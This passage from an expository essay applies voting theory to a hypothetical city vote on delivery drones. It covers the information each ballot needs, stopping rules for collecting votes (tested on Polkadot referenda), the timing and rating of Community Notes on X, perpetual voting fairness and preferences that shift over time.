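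People who care about their neighbours have a stronger reason to inform themselves. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007 that as an electorate grows, the rising number of people affected by the result roughly offsets each voter's falling chance of deciding it. Suppose the better policy is worth an average of $100 to each of a city's million residents, or $100 million in total. A 1-in-100,000 chance of securing it is worth $1,000 to the city. A voter who values a dollar for a stranger as much as one cent for herself would treat that as $10, which might justify an hour of reading. Doubling the population would double the total benefit and halve her chance of deciding the result, so her reason to read would stay about the same.

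On factual questions, a large electorate can be reliable even if each voter knows little. Condorcet's jury theorem, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies when voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. The majority is then more reliable than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each of a million residents has a 50.1% chance of being right about whether an altitude limit would reduce noise, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the chance is 49.9%, perhaps because of a misleading advertisement, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. The theorem's conclusion can also fail if each voter's chance of being right falls toward 50% too quickly as the group grows, which could happen if people put in less effort because their votes matter less.

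The theorem does not help a resident decide how much noise to accept for faster deliveries. If she has not formed a view, a larger electorate gives her less personal reason to form one. Adding voters also does not average out any effect of the question's wording. Each member of a randomly chosen panel has more influence. In an evenly split panel of 500, one vote decides the outcome about 3.6% of the time, roughly 45 times as often as in a city of a million.

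### How much each voter has to report

A person can rank three drone policies in a few seconds, but nobody will rank thousands of statements. Online platforms such as Polis and Remesh can have people vote on that many, as *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) points out.

In 2005 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm worked out how much information various rules need from voters. They counted bits, each equivalent to one yes-or-no answer, and asked how many voters must send in the worst case if the city asks its questions as efficiently as possible. They left a gap for instant runoff, which de Panafieu and colleagues closed in 2026. With m options, the amounts per voter grow as follows:

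| Rule | Growth in bits per voter | With 1,000 options, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | log m | 10 |
| Instant runoff | (log m)² | 100 |
| Bucklin | m | 1,000 |
| Borda, Copeland | m log m | 10,000 |

Bucklin counts first choices, then adds second choices, and so on until some option has a majority. Copeland scores options by the head-to-head contests they win. The figures in the last column show only the scale, without constant factors. The total is n times the amount per voter, so a larger population gives the computers more data to process without adding work for each voter.

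Instant runoff needs far less than a full ranking because the city can ask for preferences as it goes. Everyone first names a favourite. When the city eliminates an option, it asks only that option's supporters for their next choice among the remaining options. If r options remain, the least popular has at most n/r supporters, so the total number of follow-up questions is at most n/m + n/(m − 1) + … + n/3. For 1,000 options, this bound is about six per voter on average, in addition to the first question. Picking one option from a list takes about log m bits per answer.

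No other method can use much less information. De Panafieu and colleagues proved this by constructing a large family of profiles that all have the same winner, but in which combining some ballots from one profile with the rest from another can produce a different winner. If two of these profiles generated the same answers, some mixture of them would too, and the city would announce the wrong winner for the mixture. Each profile must therefore produce different answers, so the number of profiles determines the minimum number of bits. If preferences are single-peaked, instant runoff needs only about as much information as plurality.

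The step-by-step method requires people to come back. With 1,000 options there could be hundreds of rounds, and de Panafieu and colleagues warn that voters who face too many questions may give up or answer carelessly. The city could instead ask everyone to rank a fixed number of favourites at the start, but a shorter list makes it less certain that the result matches a full instant runoff.

### What short ballots can miss

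Asking voters for less information can lead the city to choose a worse policy. Distortion measures how much worse the choice can be. It is the highest possible ratio, given what voters reported, of the best option's total welfare to that of the option the rule picks.

Suppose each resident has 100 points of welfare to divide among the three policies:

| Residents | Ban | Limits | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
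| 340,000 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| 330,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 330,000 | 0 | 49 | 51 |

Plurality picks the ban, which is worth 11.6 million points in total. Limits would be worth 60.4 million, about 5.2 times as much. For plurality with three options, the worst possible ratio is 5.5. A city of three million with the same proportions would have the same ratio, so extra voters do not make up for the missing information.

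A slightly longer ballot can help. If the city asks residents to tick every policy worth at least 30 points to them, limits get a million ticks, free permission gets 670,000 and the ban gets 340,000. Debmalya Mandal and colleagues began studying this trade-off between bits and distortion in 2019. The following year, Mandal, Nisarg Shah and David Woodruff proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, guaranteeing a distortion of d among m options takes about m/d bits per voter, or m/d³ if the city may choose its questions at random. With 1,000 options, guaranteeing a distortion of 10 therefore takes about 100 bits per voter, or 1 bit with random questions, before those factors.

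These results assume that everyone has the same total welfare to divide. If drones matter much more to the nurse than to the engineer, the calculation understates what she stands to lose. The calculation also assumes that residents know whether a policy is worth 30 points to them.

### Asking only the next useful question

Most votes can be settled with fewer questions than the worst case requires. If nearly everyone ranks limits first, the city can stop after asking each voter one question. Shah and Yu study methods in which each question asks for a voter's next favourite, starting from the top. They compare each method with a hypothetical one that is given all the rankings in advance and uses only enough questions to prove who won. The competitive ratio is the largest multiple of that minimum that the real method may need.

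For plurality, the best possible ratio is 2. Even the imaginary rival must question at least half the voters, because if more than half were silent, they might all support another option. Asking everybody therefore takes at most twice as many questions. In a city of a million voters, proving the winner with certainty takes at least 500,000 answers, while a random sample of 18,400 can identify the winner with high confidence unless the race is close.

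For the Borda count, no method can guarantee a ratio below 3, and the ratio for the best method Shah and Yu found grows no faster than √m. A simpler method is to ask everyone for their first choice, then their second, and so on, and after each round to stop questioning people who have already ranked every option that could still win. For example, if only the ban and limits can still win, residents who have ranked both are asked no more questions.

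Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner have a worst-case ratio that grows in proportion to m. In the proof, nearly half the voters rank two serious contenders at the bottom, so the city must go through every option ranked above them to learn which of the two those voters prefer. An app that could ask directly about the two contenders would avoid this problem.

The problem was much milder in real data. Shah and Yu tested the simpler method on at least 7,000 sets of complete rankings for each rule. It typically needed about twice the minimum number of questions, with no clear increase as the number of options grew. The same was true for the Condorcet rules they tested.

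All these methods assume that residents have complete rankings before the first question. If they don't, the choice of which options to show next may affect the rankings they end up with.

### Infinitely many voters

In 1970 the economist Peter Fishburn found that a society with infinitely many voters can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions without a dictator. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, explains that this depends, as in the proof of Arrow's theorem, on which groups are decisive, meaning that they get their way whenever their members agree.

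An ultrafilter is a list of groups, called decisive, that includes the whole society but not the empty group. Any group that contains a decisive group is also decisive, and so is the overlap of any two decisive groups. If we divide society into two parts, exactly one of them is decisive. An ultrafilter defines a voting rule under which society prefers one option to another if the people who prefer it form a decisive group.

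This rule cannot produce a cycle. If one decisive group prefers the ban to limits and another prefers limits to free permission, everyone who belongs to both groups prefers the ban to free permission. The overlap of the two groups is also decisive, so society prefers the ban to free permission.

In a finite society, repeatedly splitting a decisive group eventually leaves one person, who is the dictator. With infinitely many voters, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the splitting need never reach an individual. The list of decisive groups can include every group that leaves out only finitely many people, so that no single voter is decisive. The list must also include either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered voters, but not both, and exactly one side of every other division of society, chosen consistently.

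Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, showed that this achieves little. Noguchi (2010), in *Generic Impossibility of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, describes their model of a society in which each person is too small to matter, like a point on a line. No individual can be a dictator, but the splitting argument still works. If society is divided into a thousand equal parts, one of them must be decisive, and the same is true when that part is divided into a thousand. For any share of the population, however small, a smaller group can therefore impose its preferences on everyone else. Kirman and Sondermann called the imaginary individual at the end of this process an invisible dictator, whom actual people can approximate.

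Such a rule also cannot be used in practice. The standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice do not prove that the required lists exist. In *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, Mihara gives a concrete example of a rule, but computing its results takes an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions no computer program can settle. Eastaugh constructs an infinite society that a computer can describe completely, and proves that any non-dictatorial rule meeting Arrow's conditions for that society could be used to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case, so no voting app could run such a rule.

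## How long to wait before deciding

A real city has a finite number of voters, but it can rarely wait for all of them to vote. In the drone vote, ballots arrive over a month, and delivery companies want an answer sooner. But the option that leads on the fifth day may not lead on the thirtieth, so the council needs a rule for when to stop collecting votes and decide.

### A vote with a deadline

Most voting rules set a closing date or a minimum turnout in advance and don't adjust it based on the votes cast so far. In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova work out what a council should do if it can watch the votes arrive. Their model covers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to permit drones. The number of voters, N, is odd so that the full electorate cannot tie. Each voter already favours one side, never changes her mind and votes at most once. The council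 does not know how many voters support the proposal, so it starts with a uniform prior, treating every number from 0 to N as equally likely.

Votes arrive in random batches. Some days may be busier than others, but when people vote is independent of how they vote. After each batch, the council either adopts the leading option or waits another day. It receives a reward R if its choice matches the majority of all N voters, and loses κ for each day it waits. On the last day, it must adopt whichever option leads.

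The council can find the best policy by reasoning backwards from the last day. Suppose there are seven voters and three days, a correct decision is worth 10 points, and each day of waiting subtracts half a point. So far three people have voted yes and one no. The majority opposes the proposal only if all three remaining voters do, which has probability 1/14 under the uniform prior. Adopting the proposal now is therefore worth an expected 10 × 13/14, or 9.29 points.

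If the council expects a rush of votes on the third and last day, the same 3–1 lead can justify stopping on the first day but waiting on the second. Suppose there is an 88% chance that all three remaining people vote on the last day. If the council waits on the second day, it loses half a point but will probably learn the answer with certainty, so waiting is worth 9.41 points. On the first day, it would lose points for two days of waiting to reach the rush, so waiting is worth only 9.20.

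This reversal cannot happen if the council never expects a day to bring more votes than the day before. In that case, the lead it needs at a given turnout stays the same or falls as the deadline approaches. The council needs a larger lead when a correct decision is worth more relative to the harm of delay, and a smaller one when it expects fewer votes on every remaining day.

### What a lead implies about those who have not voted

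Suppose 14 of the first 20 voters in a very large electorate support a proposal and 6 oppose it. Starting from the uniform prior, the probability that most of the electorate supports it equals the probability of getting at most 14 heads in 21 tosses of a fair coin, which is 96.1%. Adopting the proposal now would therefore carry a 3.9% chance of choosing the minority's option, so a council that tolerates a 2% chance of error should wait. If the next two voters also support the proposal, the chance of error falls to 1.7%, and the council can adopt it.

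The council cannot simply wait for a lead of a particular size, because the meaning of a lead depends on turnout. The table gives the chance that the majority opposes the leading option when that option is eight votes ahead:

| Votes so far | Very large electorate | Electorate of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 14 to 6 | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| 29 to 21 | 13% | 6% |
| 54 to 46 | 21% | 0% |

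In the very large electorate, a lead of eight becomes weaker evidence as turnout grows, because chance could easily produce it among 100 voters but would rarely do so among eight. The same is true at first in the electorate of 101, but later too few voters remain to overturn the lead. After 100 votes, a lead of eight means 54 votes, which is already a majority. When Bhatt and colleagues plot the lead against turnout, the region in which the council should wait is therefore lens-shaped, narrow at both ends.

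Quorums and supermajorities follow from the same reasoning. People usually defend a quorum as a way to protect minorities or make a decision legitimate. The model contains no turnout requirement, but one emerges because a few votes reveal too little about everybody else. In a very large electorate, four unanimous votes leave a 3.1% chance of error and five leave 1.6%, so a council with a 2% tolerance can never decide on fewer than five votes. It also needs more than a bare majority, though the required share falls as turnout grows:

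| Votes cast | Votes the leading option needs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 100 | 61 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 533 | 53.3% |
| 10,000 | 5,103 | 51.0% |

A fixed tolerance leaves out the time remaining. The exact rule has no simple formula, but for large electorates Bhatt and colleagues derive a close approximation. The council should stop when

(d/s)² ÷ (1/s − 1/ŝ) ≥ 2 ln ρ − 2 ln ln ρ

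Here d is the lead, s is the number of votes cast, ŝ is the number expected by the deadline, and ρ is R divided by κ. The left side compares the lead with the uncertainty that further voting could still remove. Suppose the count is 1,040 to 960 and a correct decision is worth 100,000 days of delay, so the right side is about 18.1. If the council expects 4,000 votes by the deadline, the left side is 6.4 and the council should wait. With the same count but only 2,400 votes expected, the left side is 19.2 and the council should decide now.

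Few councils could say how many days of delay a correct decision is worth, so Bhatt and colleagues restate the rule using an error tolerance that applies until a chosen date. After that date the rule requires less evidence, and at the deadline it requires only a one-vote lead.

These figures depend on the uniform prior, which treats a landslide as no less likely than a near tie. If the city is split almost exactly in half, the first five voters will all agree in about one vote in 16, and in about half of those cases they will be on the losing side. A council that expects a close result should use a prior that reflects this and wait longer. The model also treats overriding a 50.1% majority as just as bad as overriding an 80% majority. It does not apply directly to three options, where a majority cycle would leave no majority choice to infer.

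### Polkadot's referenda

Polkadot is a blockchain network whose token holders vote on technical changes and how to spend its common funds. Software automatically carries out proposals that pass. Under the existing rule, voting lasts up to 28 days, and a proposal passes as soon as both its share of support and its turnout exceed thresholds that fall over time. At the deadline, any majority is enough, whatever the turnout.

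Bhatt and colleagues collected 1,824 referenda from June 2023 to October 2025, removed unsuitable ones and tested when their own rule would have ended the rest. Two of the three, Gehrlein and Valkanova, work for Parity Technologies, which develops Polkadot. They set the rule's parameters on the earlier half of the referenda and left them unchanged for the 466 later ones, which gave these results:

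| Error tolerance | Later referenda with a different result | Median days saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 22.0 |
| 5% | 5.2% | 20.0 |
| 2% | 1.7% | 15.0 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 11.5 |

With a 2% tolerance, the median decision came on day 11, after about 60% of eventual voters had voted. That was 15 days sooner than under Polkadot's existing rule, and the result differed from the majority at the deadline in about eight of the 466 referenda. Some of the time saved is probably because the new rule can reject proposals early as well as approve them, while the existing rule can only approve them early.

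The comparison also counts each account once, whereas Polkadot weights votes by tokens and by how long voters agree to lock them up. The account majority and the official result disagree in about 17% of referenda. The 1.7% therefore measures how often an early account majority differed from the final one. Replacing Polkadot's rule with the new rule would change many more outcomes.

The test provides even less evidence about people who never vote. An average of 159 accounts took part in the earlier referenda, and Bhatt and colleagues used the highest turnout among them, 496, as the size of the electorate. They could check whether early votes predicted later ones, but not what token holders who stayed away preferred. In a city where most residents never open the app, inferring the preferences of non-voters matters more than predicting later votes.

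Early voters were not a random sample of all voters either, so Bhatt and colleagues had to make the rule stricter until its errors in the earlier referenda were acceptable. To stay within the 2% tolerance, they set the threshold high enough for the guarantee to extend to about day 23, when about 96% of the expected voters had voted. They could make this adjustment because Polkadot had already held hundreds of similar votes. A city holding its first vote on drones has no earlier votes from which to learn how its early voters differ from the rest.

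### When later voters know more

On a new issue, people who vote late may have heard arguments or seen evidence that early voters missed. Suppose 1,000 residents vote in the first week, 600 of them in favour of drones. If early voters are representative and opinions won't change, as the model assumes, the chance that the majority is opposed is less than one in a billion. In the third week the city runs trial flights, and only 45% of those who vote afterwards are in favour. The first-week voters may have been unusually enthusiastic, or they may not have known how loud a drone is.

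Waiting until the deadline may not solve this. If half the electorate votes before the trial at 60% support and half afterwards at 45%, the final count is 52.5% in favour. Yet if the early voters would have reacted to the noise as the later ones did, only 45% of the city would support drones after hearing one. A test like the Polkadot one would count an early decision to permit drones as correct, because it matches the final tally. The council needs to keep the vote open until residents have had a chance to learn about the noise, and then let early voters change their votes. It cannot tell from the running tally how long that will take.

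The stopping rule may also change when people vote. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a minority could hold back its votes until the required lead has fallen, while a well-organised side could vote quickly and close the ballot before its opponents take part. A drone company that got its customers to vote on the first morning might end the vote before most residents had heard of it. Undecided voters have to choose between voting now with little information and waiting, risking that the vote closes first. If many of them vote early, the first ballots are a poorer guide to what people want.

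As one remedy, Bhatt and colleagues suggest opening the vote to randomly chosen groups in turn. Early and late voters would then differ only by chance in their initial views, and nobody could gain by choosing when to vote. This would also help the council see whether opinion on a new issue was changing. If 60% of the first group supported drones but only 45% of the fourth did, and both groups were large, then opinion had probably changed between the two votes, and not just who voted.

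### Why agreement between opponents takes time

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, has to decide within hours, and far more often than Polkadot does. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a form of the "bridging" described earlier.

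The software infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula it uses to predict how rater u will rate note n:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, iᵤ is how lenient the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is to people of all views. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's slant, so it is large when the two match. Only iₙ counts towards the decision to display the note.

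Suppose 80 of 100 raters lean left, with a viewpoint of +1, and 20 lean right, with a viewpoint of −1. Note A appeals to 90% of the left and 10% of the right, or 74% of all raters. Note B appeals to 70% of the left and 60% of the right, or 68% of all raters. Note A therefore ranks higher on a simple count. Note B ranks higher under the formula, which, leaving aside leniency and technical adjustments, gives A a helpfulness of 50% and a slant of 40 points, and B a helpfulness of 65% and a slant of 5 points.

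The method cannot identify a note as helpful until both sides have rated it. If only left-leaning raters have seen a note and all of them like it, either helpfulness or slant could explain the praise. The software penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as slant when it fits the formula, so in the simplest case it attributes five-sixths of the praise to slant. The note then needs ratings from the other side, which may have few raters. If a simpler rule required five ratings from each side, a note would need about 12 ratings on average when raters were evenly divided, but about 50 when only one in ten came from the smaller side.

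### Notes against the speed of posts

The latest figures come from *Fact-check?* (2026), which uses data released on 1 October 2026 about posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check. When somebody wrote a note on a post, the first note typically came half an hour after the first request to Grok. X displayed a note on 968 of the 4,565 posts that had one. On those posts, the median delay between the request and the display of a note was 7.3 hours, and in a tenth of cases it was more than 41.7 hours. The delays were longer when measured from the post itself.

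Earlier data show longer waits for a note to be written. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the median time for a health post to get a first note was 10.4 hours, with another 7.2 hours for a verdict on the note. In the same sample, 87.9% of notes never received enough ratings for a verdict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer average of 65.7 hours between post and published note from 2023 to May 2025, but a few very slow notes can raise an average far above the median.

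Posts spread faster than notes appear on them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a finding that only 13.5% of the notes that become helpful are in place by the time a post has done half its spreading. Individuals respond much sooner. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), 99.5% of misleading posts had received a fact-checking reply before X displayed a note. Somebody usually knew what was wrong with the post, and most of the remaining delay came from confirming that people on both sides agreed.

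Each hour of this delay does more harm at the start than later, whereas the stopping model assumes that every day of delay does the same harm. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a displayed note cuts later reposts by 46%. If half of a post's remaining reposts happen every three hours, a note that appears after three hours would prevent 23% of all reposts, while one that appears after 7.3 hours would prevent less than 9%. X might therefore do better to accept weaker evidence in the first hours, when the usual stopping rule requires the most evidence.

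Automated writers have increased the supply of notes but do not rate them. Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme at SpaceXAI, say that a note effectively needs ten ratings before X can display it, and that 54% of undecided notes have fewer. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), the number of notes submitted rose by 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%, so total ratings grew by only about 3%.

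The largest automated writer saves ratings with its own stopping rule, checking its pending notes every minute and withdrawing those it predicts will fail. It can withdraw a note after three ratings if it predicts failure with very high confidence, and after five it requires less confidence. In June 2026 this writer produced 52% of displayed notes while using 22% of all ratings, though it also saved ratings by choosing carefully which posts to write notes on. But once it withdraws a note, nobody can find out whether later raters would have approved it.

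Raters can still change a note's status after X displays it, until two weeks after somebody writes it, so X can act on early ratings and reverse its decision later. Chuai and colleagues studied 43,782 notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. Ratings jumped by 39% as soon as a note appeared. Raters with views similar to the writer's became more favourable, and those with opposing views became less so.

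Chuai and colleagues think many of the notes disappeared more because of polarised rating than because of poor quality. When they reran the algorithm without the opposing raters' later ratings, the scores of the lost notes rose. This is limited evidence, because removing a note's critics would raise its score whether or not they were right, and the data cannot separate honest disagreement from coordinated attacks. Whatever the reason, the ratings a note received before it appeared were a poor guide to the ratings it received afterwards.

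A city could get an answer sooner by copying X's approach. It would issue a temporary drone permit when one side gains a clear lead and keep the vote open. But X loses almost nothing by removing a note, whereas a company that had bought a fleet and hired staff would lose money if the council withdrew its permit two weeks later.

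## Options and opinions that change while votes come in

The stopping rule for yes-or-no votes assumes that the question stays the same and that residents have made up their minds. On a new issue, both assumptions are likely to be wrong. If the council issues only a temporary permit for drones in the first week, it can still switch to a better idea, such as a medical-only service that the hospital suggests in the second.

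### Proposals that arrive one at a time

In the online model of Ghasemi and colleagues, the council holds one proposal at a time. When a new one arrives, every resident adds it to her ranking. The council then either keeps its current proposal or switches to the new one, and it cannot return to a proposal it has rejected.

This resembles the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews applicants in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. The strategy most likely to hire the best applicant is to turn down roughly the first 37%, then take the first one who is better than all of them. With 20 applicants, this finds the best one about 38% of the time. Unlike the employer, the council can replace a proposal it has accepted. If only one resident's views counted, it could keep whichever proposal she preferred as each new one arrived, and end up with her favourite. That method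 fails with many residents. Ghasemi and colleagues also allow the proposals to arrive in the worst possible order, rather than in random order.

An example with eight residents shows how much harm the order of proposals can do. The ban and limits arrive first, and four residents prefer each. Suppose the council keeps the ban. Two of the ban's supporters prefer the third proposal, which everyone else ranks last, so only two residents rank the council's choice first whether or not it switches. The fourth proposal splits those two in the same way, so only one resident ranks the council's choice first. That resident prefers the fifth proposal, which the other seven rank last. The council's choice is now the favorite of at most one resident, while four still rank limits first, but the council gave up limits at the start. If it had kept limits and dropped the ban, later proposals could have split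 the supporters of limits in the same way.

When every resident has the same total welfare to divide among the proposals, the best of these five can be worth at least 25 times as much as the one the council ends up with. For m proposals and n residents, Ghasemi and colleagues prove that no rule without randomness can guarantee a distortion below ⅔m(n − ½), provided that n is a power of two and m is at least log₂n + 2. They also give a rule whose distortion never exceeds ⅔m(n + ¼). With 22 proposals and 1,048,576 residents, the lower bound is about 15 million. If the city waited for all 22 proposals and then used plurality, the distortion would be 243, whatever the population. Population matters when proposals arrive in sequence because the council can be left with one that only a single resident likes.

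The danger is much smaller if residents and proposals can be placed on a map and each resident prefers the nearer proposal, as the three councillors did when they voted on flights and fees. Distortion is then the residents' total distance from the chosen proposal divided by their total distance from the best one. When all the proposals are known in advance, the lowest distortion that a voting rule can guarantee without randomness is 3. When they arrive one by one, the lowest guarantee is between √13 (about 3.61) and 2 + √5 (about 4.24).

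An example with 20 residents shows where the extra loss comes from. Proposals A and B arrive first and tie, the council keeps B, and then C arrives:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 7 | C | B | A |

These rankings fit a map on which the residents' total distance is 47 to B and 13 to C, and another on which it is 36 to C and 10 to A. The council cannot tell which map is right, so choosing either B or C could leave residents about 3.6 times as far from the chosen proposal as from the best one. On these two maps, A is at most 2.1 times as far away as the best proposal, but the council can no longer choose it.

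A lottery avoids much of the problem, though few cities would settle a policy this way. The city could draw one resident at the start and always choose her favourite among the proposals so far. On a map, this guarantees an expected distortion below 3. Ghasemi and colleagues show that other lotteries also work online, as long as a new proposal never raises an existing one's chance of winning. Suppose the ban has a 60% chance and limits 40%, and adding a medical-only service should change the chances to 45% for the ban, 35% for limits and 20% for the service. If the city's current choice is the ban, it keeps it with probability 45/60. If its current choice is limits, it keeps them with probability 35/40. Otherwise it switches to the medical-only service, which produces exactly the new chances.

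A simpler solution is to keep rejected proposals on the ballot. A council can usually return to limits, whereas an employer may lose an applicant for good. But some residents will have voted before a proposal appeared. Suppose residents tick every policy they find acceptable, and 400,000 vote before the hospital's proposal and 200,000 after it. If 60% of residents would accept the medical service and 45% would accept limits, the app will show 120,000 ticks for the medical service and 270,000 for limits. Counting only the later voters, who saw both proposals, would correct this if they resemble the earlier ones. The council could check by asking a random sample of the early voters about the new proposal.

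### Fair shares over many decisions

A city that votes continuously on new issues will soon have a record of who usually loses. Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, proposes taking that record into account in later decisions. He describes five friends who have dinner together every week, three of whom prefer French food and two Indian. A majority vote would always choose French food, but he thinks a fair arrangement would choose Indian food 40% of the time.

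Suppose the city makes five decisions about drones, delivery robots and night-time lorries. Each time, 600,000 residents favour the companies and 400,000 favour quiet, so under majority rule the quiet side loses all five. One of Lackner's rules gives everyone a weight of 1 and adds 1 whenever they lose:

| Decision | Weighted votes for the companies | Weighted votes for quiet | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
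| 1 | 600,000 × 1 = 600,000 | 400,000 × 1 = 400,000 | companies |
| 2 | 600,000 × 1 = 600,000 | 400,000 × 2 = 800,000 | quiet |
| 3 | 600,000 × 2 = 1,200,000 | 400,000 × 2 = 800,000 | companies |
| 4 | 600,000 × 2 = 1,200,000 | 400,000 × 3 = 1,200,000 | companies, by a tie-break |
| 5 | 600,000 × 2 = 1,200,000 | 400,000 × 4 = 1,600,000 | quiet |

The minority wins two decisions out of five, which matches its share of the population. But the rule works less well with more groups. If blocs of 50%, 30% and 20% each want something different every time, the largest wins six of the first ten decisions, the second wins four and the smallest wins none. The rule raises losers' weights but leaves winners' weights unchanged. Lackner and Maly (2021), in a second paper called *Perpetual Voting*, prove that no rule that does this can always give blocs their proportional share.

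Lowering voters' weights each time they win works better. Under a rule called Perpetual PAV, a voter who has won w times has a weight of 1/(w + 1). The three blocs then win five, three and two of the ten decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) states the general aim that a group with α% of the voters should be able to control α% of the decisions.

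Lackner has two further aims. Unanimous votes should not affect the other results, and nobody should lose indefinitely. Perpetual PAV achieves neither. Suppose the city first holds two unanimous votes. Everyone's weight falls to 1/3, and the companies' side then wins the first two contested decisions instead of only the first. Officials could therefore delay the minority's turn by filling the agenda with uncontested votes. Of the eight rules that Lackner compared, only Perpetual Consensus meets all three aims. Under this rule, everyone's weight rises by 1 after each decision, and the winners share a deduction equal to the number of voters.

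Guarantees to individuals mean little in a large city. One of Lackner's rules adds 1 to a voter's weight after each loss and resets it to 1 after a win, which ensures that nobody in a group of n voters loses 2n − 2 times in a row. That is 16 decisions for a committee of nine, but almost two million for a city of a million. No rule can always let each person win a share of decisions in line with how many people agree with her, either. Suppose eight residents vote on three yes-or-no questions, and each gives a different one of the eight possible sets of answers. Whatever the city decides, one resident loses all three votes, although half the group voted her way each time.

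Counting wins also treats a vote on park benches as equal to a vote on drones, unless somebody decides how much each should count. Lackner doubts that favouring minorities is always right in high-stakes politics, particularly when some opinions are extreme and harmful. His rules also assume that everybody votes every time. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* that this is rare.

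Voters can also free ride. When an option is certain to win, its supporters gain by not voting or by voting for something else, because they get the result they want and keep the same voting weight as people who lost. Normally they can only guess when this is safe, but with a live running total they would know.

### Decisions that change what people want

Once drones are flying, residents may come to like or hate them, and this will affect the next vote. *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) gives the example of MoveOn, an American advocacy group that then had more than five million members. When MoveOn campaigns for a cause, its members' views of that cause usually change, and it then has to choose its next cause.

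In their model, the city starts with a profile of rankings and chooses an option. Each resident then keeps her ranking or switches to another, with probabilities that depend on her current ranking and the option chosen. A plan that specifies a choice for every possible profile is an ordinary aggregation rule. The model adds a reward, a number that the designer assigns to each choice in each profile. The best plan has the highest expected total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

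Suppose 55% of residents want to ban drones and 45% want to permit them. If the city bans them, nobody's opinion changes. If it permits them, a tenth of the remaining opponents get used to the noise each month, so support rises to 50.5% in the second month, 55.5% in the third and 59.9% in the fourth. Let the reward each month be the percentage of residents who agree with the current policy, and let each month count 10% less than the one before. The total reward is then 550 for a ban and about 710 for a permit, so the best plan by this measure is to permit drones against the wishes of today's majority and wait for opinion to change.

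The result reverses if the city instead earns one point for every month in which the majority gets its way, since the ban then scores 10 and the permit 9. The designer can also impose constraints. Requiring the city to choose a Condorcet winner whenever one exists, for instance, again leads to the ban. So a rule can aim to satisfy as many people as possible over the years, to reach agreement, or to get the best long-run result that never overrides a current majority. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, work out which rewards agree with utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by people's total welfare. The city would still have to decide whether to measure that welfare by people's current preferences or by those its decision will give them.

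Parkes and Procaccia's algorithms become practical by tracking how many residents hold each ranking instead of who holds it. But with a million residents and three policies, there are still about 8 × 10²⁷ possible combinations of counts. Rounding to whole percentages would reduce these to about 97 million, if the same probabilities apply to everyone.

The probabilities are harder to obtain. Parkes and Procaccia take them as given and suggest starting with a few rough types of people and refining those types over time. On a new issue nobody has the data, and a drone company would have an incentive to estimate that opponents will come to accept drones. If a tenth of the supporters turned against drones each month instead, the permit would do worse than the ban from the first month on. A short trial in a few districts would give the council some data for its estimates.

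The example also counts a resident who has stopped minding the noise the same as one who has given up complaining, so a city that followed the plan could raise its score by wearing people down. Arrow foresaw this problem with methods of choice that change people's values.

### Running totals that influence later votes

Opinions may also shift before the city decides anything, because residents can see how others have voted. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how seeing other people's choices affected 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them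 how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting from zero.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. Song rankings also differed from world to world. The songs that independent listeners liked most rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of a song called "Lockdown" in *The New York Times Magazine*. It ranked 26th among independent listeners, but first in one world and 40th in another.

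The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order and then in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater the second time. The songs' positions may explain part of this increase, since people are more likely to try whatever is at the top of a list. A voting app with a thousand proposals has the same problem and could reduce it by showing them in random order.

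A falsely high count can also make an option popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the songs' popularity rankings in an experiment with 12,207 participants. Most songs that falsely appeared popular became popular, though the very best songs eventually recovered.

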